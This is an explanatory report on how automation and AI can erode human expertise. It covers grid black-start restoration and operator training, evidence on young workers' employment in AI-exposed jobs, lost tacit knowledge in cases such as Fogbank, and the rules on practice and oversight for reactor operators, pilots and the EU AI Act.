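At 50 hertz, the wavelength is about 6,000 kilometres, so a 300-kilometre line held at 400 kilovolts at one end would reach about 421 kilovolts at the other. A small generator makes the problem worse because the line also raises the voltage at the generator's end. Operators can connect equipment that absorbs the excess, lower the generator's voltage or choose a shorter route. They manage voltage every day, but normally many large generators are holding it steady.

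Next they reconnect customers, a block at a time, to give the generators something to supply. Each block slows the generators until their automatic controls respond. The frequency initially falls at this rate:

fall in hertz per second = normal frequency × added load ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity)

H is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply full output from their stored energy alone. If 200 megawatts of generation are running with an H of 4, adding 10 megawatts of load makes the frequency fall at 0.31 hertz per second. On a grid with 300,000 megawatts running, the same load would make it fall at 0.0002 hertz per second, which is too small to notice. Years of normal balancing therefore give an operator little feel for how a small grid behaves.

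PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, advises operators to keep each block below about 5 percent of the generating capacity already running, which is 10 megawatts in this example. But after a long outage, heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners all switch on together, so an area that normally uses 10 megawatts may draw 20. The frequency would fall twice as fast. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves and the operators have to begin again. The operators' usual forecasts no longer apply, so they must estimate the demand from the weather, the time of day and the length of the outage.

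By this stage there may be several *islands*, separate areas that each run at their own frequency. To join two of them, operators have to match their voltages and frequencies and close a breaker when the two waves are in step. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, the waves drift apart by 36 degrees every second, so they stay within 10 degrees of each other for only about half a second at a time. At 0.02 hertz, the window lasts nearly three seconds. Automatic devices can time the closing or block a bad one, but operators have to judge whether the islands are steady enough to join. A bigger island handles new load better, but more people lose power again if it collapses.

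A written plan covers much of the restoration, but operators have to depart from it when a line on the planned route is damaged or a generator won't start. They also have limited time, because the batteries that power substation controls last only hours. Once the batteries at a substation run down, someone has to go there.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015 attackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to an alert from the US government's industrial cybersecurity team. The attackers also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls and damaged the devices that let control rooms operate substations remotely.

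The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. They restored supply within about three to six hours, according to a 2016 analysis by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information on threats. The control systems took much longer to repair, so the companies had to keep running parts of their networks manually.

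This is good evidence that a manual fallback can work when the software is unavailable. The companies had equipment that people could operate on site, and enough people who knew how. But Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that many US systems had no manual backup. On those systems, even a highly skilled crew would have had little to operate.

The national transmission grid still had power, though, so this was not a black start, and the crews did not have to balance a small isolated grid or revive a power station. The outage also affected only a tiny share of the country's customers, and no AI was involved. Nobody tested the crews, so their success doesn't show whether remote control had weakened their skills.

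In a 2017 study, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and the US energy regulator, FERC, examined whether American companies could restore a grid without their control software. NERC writes and enforces the reliability standards for the continent's main grids. The companies that volunteered expected that they could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly, with more people in the field and more instructions by telephone. The number of available staff therefore matters as much as their skill. The study relied largely on plans and what the companies said about them, and no company had to restore a dead grid.

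### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was a much harder test. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 after a rapid rise in voltage caused generators to disconnect one after another, which pushed the voltage up further. The times below are in Spanish time and come from the October 2025 factual report of the expert panel investigating the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, and from ENTSO-E's published chronology.

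| Step | Time | Time since blackout |
|---|---|---|
| First line from France carries power into Spain again | 12:44 | 11 minutes |
| Link from Morocco restored | 13:04 | 31 minutes |
| Several Spanish hydroelectric stations have begun a black start | By about 13:30 | About 1 hour |
| First Portuguese black-start station running | 16:11 | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| Second Portuguese black-start station running | 17:26 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
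| First line between Spain and Portugal restored | 18:36 | 6 hours 3 minutes |
| Portuguese transmission grid restored | 00:22 | 11 hours 49 minutes |
| Spanish transmission grid restored | About 04:00 | About 15½ hours |

Operators in Spain and Portugal rebuilt a grid serving more than 50 million people in less than a day, which few of them could have done before. This counts against the claim that modern control-room staff can no longer manage without normal automation. However, Spain's operators had a great advantage because they could build on a strong supply of power from France and Morocco. Portugal borders only Spain, so it had to rely on its own power stations for six hours.

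Both Portuguese stations started only after failed attempts. The chronology does not attribute the failures to a lack of skill, and a generator can fail to start even when its operators know it well. But the delay shows why a grid needs more than one black-start station, and an organisation that judges its readiness only by how many experts it has will overestimate it.

The events before the collapse show why too much shouldn't be expected of human operators. In the preceding half-hour, power had begun to swing back and forth across the European grid. Operators cut exports to France and connected more lines inside Spain, which calmed the swings but also raised the voltage. The blackout came about half a minute after the first large loss of generation, too soon for anyone to diagnose the problem and fix it. Fast automatic voltage control could have helped then, but people were essential in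 the hours that followed.

Investigators did not attribute the blackout to AI, and they had no measure of how well the same operators would have done ten years earlier. The event therefore shows that a restoration could succeed in 2025, but not whether the skills it required were improving or declining.

### How often operators rehearse

Operators almost never perform a real black start, so they depend on training. NERC's standards require companies that run transmission grids to train their operators in restoration every year. The training must cover the company's restoration plan and priorities, the routes for sending power to other stations, and how to join restored areas. Field staff with special restoration tasks need only two hours of training every two years.

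Reliability coordinators, the regional bodies that oversee several companies, must hold two restoration drills or simulations a year and invite each company in their plan to at least one every two years. If a company with five shift crews went only that often and sent one crew each time, each crew would take part once in ten years. Many companies do more, and the yearly training still reaches everyone. But even a year is a long gap, given that people in the Psychological Bulletin meta-analysis lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months. That figure is only a rough guide, because restoration relies more on planning than on physical skill.

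NERC and European rules both require a test of each black-start unit at least every three years. A typical test shows that the unit can start without outside power and energise the equipment next to it, but not whether operators can use it to restore the rest of the grid. Operators practise that on a simulator, because a live drill would mean cutting power to a city.

Great Britain instead sets a target for how quickly power must be restored. By 31 December 2026, its system operator must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. This target is closer to what the public needs than a required number of training hours, and it lets the operator choose how to combine people, software and equipment. But without a real blackout, the operator can only use models and partial tests to show that it would meet the target.

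Grid operators in North America must pass an examination to be certified. To stay certified, they need between 140 and 200 hours of approved training every three years, depending on the type of certificate, and at least 30 of those hours must involve simulation. Operators who complete the hours don't have to repeat the examination, whereas airline pilots must regularly show an examiner that they can still fly. A grid operator could therefore attend every course and stay certified despite being poor at restoring a grid.

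### A small workforce

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only about 10,000 power distributors and dispatchers in the country, spread across many companies and several shifts. It classifies the job as one that usually needs more than a year of on-the-job training. Passing NERC's certification exam can take less time, but a new operator also has to learn one company's lines, substations and restoration plan. In an emergency, a certified operator from another region could help with general tasks but would not know which local route to energise first.

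The bureau's projections combine dispatchers with people who run power stations. The bureau expects employment in this group to fall over the decade, but it also expects thousands of openings a year to replace people who retire or move to other occupations. If employers left those jobs unfilled to save on salaries, employment would fall faster than projected.

In 2017 the US Department of Energy reported that about a quarter of employees at electricity and gas utilities would be ready to retire within five years. That figure includes office staff and line workers as well as control-room operators, and not everyone who is ready to retire leaves. Good public data on the age and turnover of control-room staff alone are scarce. Each company has its own figures and could combine them with a record of who has led a restoration drill. A manager might then find that only two of ten certified operators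 had ever practised joining islands, the separately powered sections of a grid.

### How far AI has entered the control room

AI affects operators' skill very differently depending on whether it makes forecasts, recommends actions or controls breakers itself. AI forecasting may barely change what operators do, since they have used computer forecasts for decades. AI advice could replace some of the thinking that keeps them in practice. Direct control could remove the operator's task altogether.

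Most of the AI that utilities have described does forecasting or helps with maintenance. Grid operators from Australia, California, Ireland, Denmark, Texas and Great Britain exchanged information about AI in September 2024, and most were still exploring its use in operations, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024). *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that US utilities were using it to predict demand and decide which equipment to repair first, but that uneven results and the difficulty of auditing them were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read or why it had acted as it did.

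The next step is for AI to advise operators. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as a way to give operators recommendations during critical moments. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding tools to support operators in real time. However, funding a tool does not mean that crews already rely on it every shift.

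AI directly controls some industrial equipment on a small scale. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers factories and water plants as well as power grids, lists examples at each level of an industrial system. Some modern local controllers run small models that detect faults or balance loads. At higher levels, AI usually predicts maintenance needs or makes recommendations to operators, and large language models are mostly used in business offices. None of these accounts describes a grid operator that lets AI restore a network without human approval.

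New York may soon provide a fuller account of how utilities use AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. They must also disclose their policies for managing it. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that they must report twice a year. Known uses include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and finding trees that threaten lines in drone images.

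Utility Dive called the order an audit and quoted the commission's concern about a "growing dependency" on AI. The order opened an inquiry, so it contains no findings about utilities' staff. The risks it lists are mainly faults in the technology, such as invented answers, bias, cyberattacks and systems that break down in unfamiliar conditions. A utility could answer the order fully without revealing whether anyone can still do the work by hand. The commission could find out by asking, for each use of AI, who would take over and when they last practised.

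### What the official warnings say

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in grid operations, NERC warned that operators who mostly supervise an AI system could drift "out of the loop", losing their grasp of what it is doing, and could come to approve its recommendations out of habit. Both problems can arise while operators still have their skills, although years of habitual approval would also deprive them of practice.

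The clearest official warning about skill loss came in December 2025 from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies. They say staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI or the wider system fails. They also warn that staff may misread the AI's output or be unable to repair it. The nine agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

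The guidance advises companies to teach staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound and feel of a machine. Companies should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. They should also limit the AI's direct control of equipment when no person is involved. The guidance is voluntary and includes no measurements of skill loss.

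The agencies argue that keeping people involved in decisions also keeps them trained for an emergency, but this needs more support. A company could comply with a rule that a human must approve every action, yet its operators might approve actions out of habit, as NERC fears, and get almost no practice.

The guidance also notes that AI can become less accurate when conditions differ from those in its training data. A black start is an extreme case because demand follows no normal pattern and many measurements may be missing. An AI service that needs an internet connection may also be unavailable. Operators could therefore be without reliable AI advice when they face unfamiliar decisions. Utilities could reduce that risk by training a tool on simulated restorations and running it on site with its own power supply.

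### How strong the case is

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports 15 usable questionnaire responses from Nordic grid operators. The operators said that less predictable generation was making them do more active balancing. They saw automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need, partly because earlier tools had been outdated or too numerous. The sample is too small to represent the profession, and the questionnaire did not test skill. Still, if operators are doing more balancing than before, they continue to get some practice despite automation.

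Like pilots, grid operators supervise reliable automation, and restoring a grid requires a lot of the mental tracking that pilots struggled with in the simulator. But pilots once flew by hand on every flight, whereas grid operators never did black starts routinely. Because they had no routine practice to lose, AI is more likely to weaken the everyday skills that restoration builds on, such as sensing that a measurement is wrong or predicting how voltage will respond to a switch.

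Automation also prevents some of the outages in which operators would need to restore power by hand. Many distribution companies have equipment that finds a fault, isolates it and reroutes power without waiting for an operator. In a 2014 report on several US utilities, the Department of Energy found that such systems, which used conventional automation, cut the number of customers interrupted in an outage by up to 45 percent and the total minutes of interruption by up to 51 percent. The average reductions were smaller. If a utility gave up these systems to keep its crews in practice, more customers would lose power in routine outages.

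Grid companies could measure skill loss more easily than most employers because their operators already spend hours on simulators. Before introducing an AI adviser, a company could record how long each crew takes to restore a simulated grid, how often an island collapses and how quickly the crew notices a false reading. It could repeat the test every six months with the adviser switched off, using new scenarios of similar difficulty. Introducing the adviser to crews in random order, as Gan and Gan propose for checking tools, would help show whether it had caused any decline.

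## Entry-level jobs, and how long lost expertise takes to rebuild

A grid company needs newcomers to replace the operators who retire, however well it trains its crews. So does any field that wants people able to take over from a machine. Since late 2022, US employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI while growing in others. Economists disagree about how big the gap is and how much of it AI caused.

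### Young workers on the payroll

The best-known estimate comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The paper ranks occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work a large language model could speed up, and divides them into five groups.

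Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would be if they had kept pace with the other groups. The shortfall has grown from 15 percent in July 2025.

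Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent over the period, so there is no sign of mass job losses in the records. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and young workers in exposed jobs left those jobs less often than before.

Judging by records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, the fall was concentrated in occupations where people tend to have AI do tasks for them. There was no similar fall in occupations where people mostly use it to improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people use but haven't written down. Consistent with this, experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. If this explanation is right,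 AI makes tacit knowledge more valuable while removing some of the jobs in which people acquire it.

### Firms that adopted AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead of occupations. The May 2026 version of their paper uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from 281,111 US firms, up to March 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work, which 10,433 firms had done.

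Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing. The junior decline at the adopters was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI. Tasks that AI could do also became less common in their advertisements for juniors, though this result is only marginally significant.

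Adopters hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison implied. The paper calls this a reduction of about 80 percent, but it divides by 5.06, which appears to be the average for all firms. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms, and the paper's descriptive figures imply that they hired roughly 15 juniors per quarter. On that base, the reduction is closer to 25 percent, which also fits the 9 percent result much better. About 1.1 fewer juniors left per quarter, so the net loss was 2.9 per quarter. Over six quarters, that is about 17 people, or 8 percent of the juniors at an average adopter.

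The decline began in early 2023, before most of these firms had advertised for anyone to work on AI, which makes it harder to attribute to AI adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, but they can't test this with their data. When they measured time from each firm's first advertisement for AI work, junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This makes AI a more plausible cause, but firms choose when to adopt AI, and they may plan to invest in it and to hire fewer juniors together.

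### Interest rates, overhiring and education

In *Looking for the Ladder*, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet question whether AI is removing entry-level jobs. They found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). If AI were replacing beginners in particular, junior advertisements should have fallen further. The fall began around the time the US central bank started raising interest rates, in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were also starting to cut back.

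A general hiring slowdown can look like one that mainly affects young workers. Suppose a firm halves its hiring at every level. Everyone aged 22 to 25 ages out of that group within four years, so with half as many recruits the group shrinks quickly. Most of the firm's 40-year-olds already have their jobs, so their number hardly changes. Google sells AI and has an interest in the answer, but this mechanism is real, and any study that counts workers by age has to account for it.

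Brynjolfsson and colleagues have replies to most of these objections. Among young workers, employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the gap to 17.8 points. Leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly, and it kept widening after interest rates stopped rising. The interest-rate adjustment is imperfect because it relies on pre-2020 data that mainly reflect goods-producing industries, and it may miss what happened in offices.

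Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves a gap of 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Young workers' relative position in them has dropped 30 points since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

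### What public data show

ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 in the ADP records for a similar period. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show gaps of more than 20 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Changes to the survey's weights may explain some of the difference.

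*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used two other public sources: employers' administrative records and a monthly household survey. The table shows the paper's results converted to percentages.

| Data | Comparison | Young workers' relative shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, to June 2026 | Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations against the rest | 19% |
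| Employers' records, to the end of 2025 | Ages 22–24 against 35–44, exposed industries against others | 16% |
| Household survey, to September 2026 | Ages 22–25 against 30–49, exposed occupations against others | 12% |
| American Community Survey, to 2024 | Youngest workers, most exposed fifth of occupations against the least | 2 points |

The household survey result depends on weighting each occupation in each state by its size. When they all count equally, the result drops to 2 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

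Meng and Chen also applied their method to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and found relative declines of about 15 and 18 percent among young workers in the same industries. Those declines came before generative AI, so a similar decline now does not by itself show that AI is the cause. The recent episode differs in that older workers' employment in exposed industries roughly held steady, whereas in the earlier recessions they lost jobs too.

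Several studies find little or no effect. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the fall in early-career employment was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use. Baird and colleagues found that companies that adopted Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear overall decline in AI-exposed jobs relative to other jobs.

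Some of these findings are weaker than they sound. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that US workers spent only 4 to 6 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving about 2 percent of their hours. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, total employment would have fallen by only about 2 percent. Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison and could not rule out a fall of that size.

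An overall effect this small could still be large for young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a 2 percent cut that fell entirely on them would remove at least a fifth of their jobs. The cuts probably haven't fallen only on them. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found a 12.4 percent decline among 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries and, as Meng and Chen report, attributed up to a quarter of it to interest rates. Young people's access to exposed jobs has very likely narrowed, and AI may well be part of the cause, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its share.

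### From fewer beginners to fewer experts

A field with 1,000 experts that loses 4 percent of them each year needs 40 newcomers a year to stay the same size. Each year's total is 96 percent of the previous year's plus the new arrivals, so the field shrinks if intake drops. The table shows a severe cut in intake and a cut of one fifth. The smaller cut is close to the 19 percent gap in the ADP records.

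| Years after the cut | Experts left if intake falls to 10 | Experts left if intake falls to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 862 | 963 |
| 10 | 749 | 933 |
| 20 | 582 | 888 |

The number of experts would eventually settle at 250 with the severe cut and 800 with the smaller one. A fall as large as economists have measured would therefore take decades to cause a serious shortage, if it got no worse.

The table counts newcomers as experts from their first day. If they need five years of training, the number of experts stays the same for the first five years, and every later figure in the table applies five years later. Suppose employers notice the problem in year ten, when 862 experts are left, and go back to taking on 40 beginners a year. The total keeps falling until year 15, when it reaches 749, because only the small groups already in training qualify before then. With 40 new experts a year after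 that, the field needs another 17 years to make up half the shortfall. To get back to 1,000 within ten years, it would have to train about 60 a year, with a quarter fewer experts to teach them.

The headcount leaves out some reasons for optimism. Many young people in exposed jobs, such as customer service, would never have become the specialists a company calls in an emergency. Others may enter the field later from another job. If AI lets each expert do a third more work, 750 can do what 1,000 did before, but only while the AI is working.

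### Trainees who only watched

A field can also keep hiring beginners but fail to train them. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes this in robotic surgery. Beane spent two years observing operations at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at others. The robots had no AI; a surgeon at a console remotely controlled the instruments inside the patient.

In open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant. A trainee starts by holding tissue out of the way, goes on to stitching, and takes over more of the operation as the surgeon comes to trust them. A surgical robot lets the surgeon control the camera and the instruments alone. A trainee can take over the console only if the surgeon gives it up, and the surgeon has little reason to, because a beginner is slower and makes more mistakes. Trainees therefore spent most of the robotic operations watching.

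Only a minority became competent, largely outside the official programme. They specialised in robotic surgery early, with less general training as a result, spent long hours on simulators and watching recorded operations, and found chances to operate with less supervision than the rules required. Beane concluded that the profession was producing fewer skilled robotic surgeons than it needed, and that those surgeons were narrowly specialised.

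The hospitals had not set out to save money on trainees, and a count of trainees would not have revealed the problem. This observational study can't show how much worse the other trainees were, because nobody tested them all on the same operation. But it explains how never-skilling happens in a workplace full of experts. Beginners had gotten practice because surgeons needed their help, and they lost that practice when surgeons stopped needing help.

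### Who pays for the practice

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, models this problem in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). In the model, beginners pick up tacit knowledge by doing simple tasks alongside experts. If AI does those tasks, experts produce more today, but the next generation knows less and has less to teach the one after it, which slows later growth.

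Ide shows that a competitive market automates more entry-level work than is good for society, because training a beginner also benefits the people that beginner will later teach, who cannot pay for it. Employers therefore pass some of the harm on to people who haven't started work yet, whereas the organisation in Gan and Gan's main example bears all the harm from its own small reserve.

Ide roughly calculates that automating entry-level work could reduce the long-run growth of US output per person by between 0.05 and 0.35 percentage points a year. If the automation also raised output by 5 percent immediately, slower growth would cancel that gain in about 14 years at the high end of his range, or about a century at the low end. Most people would accept the trade if the gain lasted a century, but many would refuse it if the gain lasted only 14 years. We therefore can't use the model to judge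 whether the automation is worthwhile until someone measures how much beginners learn from the tasks AI is taking over. In the model, AI assistants also help people who missed out on early training, but they give beginners less reason to acquire the skill.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that US submarines carry on Trident missiles. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it from 1975 to 1989. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, according to the GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

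The agency built a new plant, but the material its engineers produced in 2007 had problems in testing. They had a working process in 2008, eight years after the decision to refurbish. According to the GAO, the trouble cost nearly $70 million and delayed the programme by a year. Building and approving a plant for hazardous work takes years in any case, so lost knowledge accounts for only part of the eight years.

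According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the engineers carefully reconstructed the old process but still got poor results. They eventually traced the problem to modern suppliers' better cleaning of one ingredient, which removed an impurity that the original had contained. The workers of the 1980s had never known that Fogbank's quality depended on that impurity.

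Better record-keeping would have saved a lot of time, but even complete instructions from the original team would have left out the impurity, because the team didn't know it mattered. A sample of the old ingredient would have helped more than another manual. Retired workers could not have supplied the missing fact either, although they might have noticed sooner that a batch looked wrong. Agencies that rehire retired programmers to maintain COBOL have an easier task, because the old program still runs and the programmers can observe what it does.

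### What weapons designers could not write down

Several years earlier, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had asked how much of the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons exists only in people. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they interviewed current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. The designers used elaborate computer programs, but these simplified the physics, so designers had to judge when to trust a result. They developed that judgement by predicting how a test explosion would go and then seeing what happened, much as Bainbridge's plant operators learned by acting and watching the result.

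MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if such judgement passes only from person to person, a long enough break could destroy it. A country might then have to partly reinvent the bomb, even with all the documents in its archives. As evidence, they noted that the Soviet Union took four years after 1945 to test its first bomb, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it a detailed description of the US plutonium bomb. Britain, which had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos during the war, decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one in October 1952. The wartime US project had taken about three years, though it started with far less knowledge.

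The comparison is suggestive but imprecise. Every country spent much of its time making plutonium or enriched uranium, and having a description of a bomb doesn't speed that up. No other country put as much money and labour into the work as the United States had.

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so almost nobody who designs weapons there today has checked a prediction against a nuclear explosion. The laboratories have still assessed the stockpile every year since the mid-1990s, with much better simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear blast. This suggests that an organisation can replace some tacit knowledge if it spends heavily and starts while the old experts are still around. It doesn't show whether today's staff could design a new weapon that worked the first time, because nobody has detonated one.

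### How fast a production line forgets

Economists can measure forgetting more exactly when a company makes the same thing many times. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. The labour needed for each aircraft fell as the company gained experience. When orders slumped in the mid-1970s, Lockheed slowed production, and later aircraft took more labour than earlier ones had. That rise doesn't fit an ordinary learning curve, in which experience only accumulates.

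Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4 percent of its accumulated experience each month. What remains after m months is

share remaining = 0.96^m

so 61 percent is left after a year and half after about 17 months. New production replaces the loss as long as the line is busy enough. By an old rule of thumb in the aircraft industry, doubling experience cuts the labour per aircraft by about 20 percent. Losing half of it would therefore raise labour by 25 percent.

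The figure describes the company, not its individual workers. Lockheed lost experience when it laid people off or moved them to other jobs, and when those who stayed got rusty. The rate can also vary widely. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated that US shipyards building Liberty ships in the Second World War lost about a quarter of their experience every month, while a later re-analysis by Peter Thompson found much slower forgetting. The rate of 4 percent a month would therefore need to be checked before anyone applied it to radiologists or grid operators.

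### Could AI speed up relearning?

The Finnish accountants needed about two years to get their skills back, and they still had the old program to copy from. Under Gan and Gan's reserve rule, an organisation that can retrain people quickly needs to keep less skill in reserve, so faster relearning would help more than almost anything else.

Some evidence suggests that recorded expert work can help. The AI assistant in the customer-support study had learned from past chats. Agents with two months' experience who used it performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. This comparison measures performance with the assistant, though performance during the outages suggests that part of the gain would have lasted without it.

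AI tutors have taught physical skills too. Fazlollahi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students to practise removing a simulated brain tumour with feedback from an AI tutor, with remote coaching from a human expert, or with no feedback. Those with the AI tutor improved the most. In a follow-up the next year, the research group reported that the tutor had also had unintended effects, including slowing students' movements. These were beginners on a simulator, so the trial doesn't show that an AI tutor can produce a competent surgeon. But such a tutor could give trainees like those Beane studied some of the practice they lost because of the console.

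An AI tutor teaches what its designers thought to measure, so it would run into the Fogbank problem. An AI that had studied every manual and hours of video from the 1980s plant would have taught a process that no longer worked, because nobody had recorded the impurity. Recording the conditions as well as the instructions would give a tutor a better chance. A company could store raw measurements, samples, failed attempts and the experts' reasons for overruling a machine, even when nobody yet knows which of these matter.

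AI may be more useful for rediscovering a method than for teaching it, if there is a quick way to tell whether an attempt worked. Agents rebuilding old video games can compare each attempt with the original in seconds. An AI model might well have suggested an impurity to the Fogbank engineers years earlier, but they would still have had to make and test each batch.

If an organisation plans to retrain its staff with an AI tutor after its AI service fails, it would need a copy of the tutor that can run without that service.

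## Keeping human skill in reserve or relying on other machines

To stay in practice, US law requires nuclear reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts and airline pilots to make a minimum number of landings. Those who fall short cannot do the job until they have caught up. People who oversee AI are seldom required to practise. An organisation that wants them to be able to take over from the AI has to decide how much practice to pay for, and whether the money would be better spent on a second machine.

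### Jobs where practice is compulsory

US federal regulations in eCFR's *Part 55* (1987) require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep their licences active. That is about a ninth of a full-time job. Only shifts in a post that requires a licence count, so watching colleagues isn't enough. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under a qualified colleague's direction before they return, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

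An operator who works seven quiet shifts gets no practice in handling emergencies, so the rules also require an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which can last up to two years. In the standard training programme, operators rehearse a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and the failure of an automatic control system every two years. They can use a simulator for anything they cannot do at the plant. A plant may design its own programme instead if the regulator approves it.

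Airline pilots have a lighter rule. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and those made in an approved simulator count. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three take-offs and landings under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes this as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights.

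Meeting the US minimum number of landings is not enough to maintain a pilot's skill. The long-haul first officers whom Haslbeck and Hoermann tested averaged 2.4 landings a month, more than twice that minimum, but still flew less precisely than their short-haul colleagues. The rule also doesn't cover the tasks that pilots found hardest in Casner's simulator, such as navigating without the flight management computer.

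Gan and Gan suggest applying three parts of the reactor rules to people who check an AI's work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that people need to catch, not on hours.

### What the EU will require of overseers

The EU's AI Act has broader rules, which cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers of these "high-risk" systems must ensure that people can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and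 authority", and must suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither article specifies how overseers should prove their competence, or how often. An organisation could train a reviewer once, have her approve the AI's answers for five years, and still argue that it had complied. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* therefore calls for reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system, and for employers to schedule regular practice without it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for police and border control. Having two people check also offers less protection if both have relied on the same system to do the matching for years.

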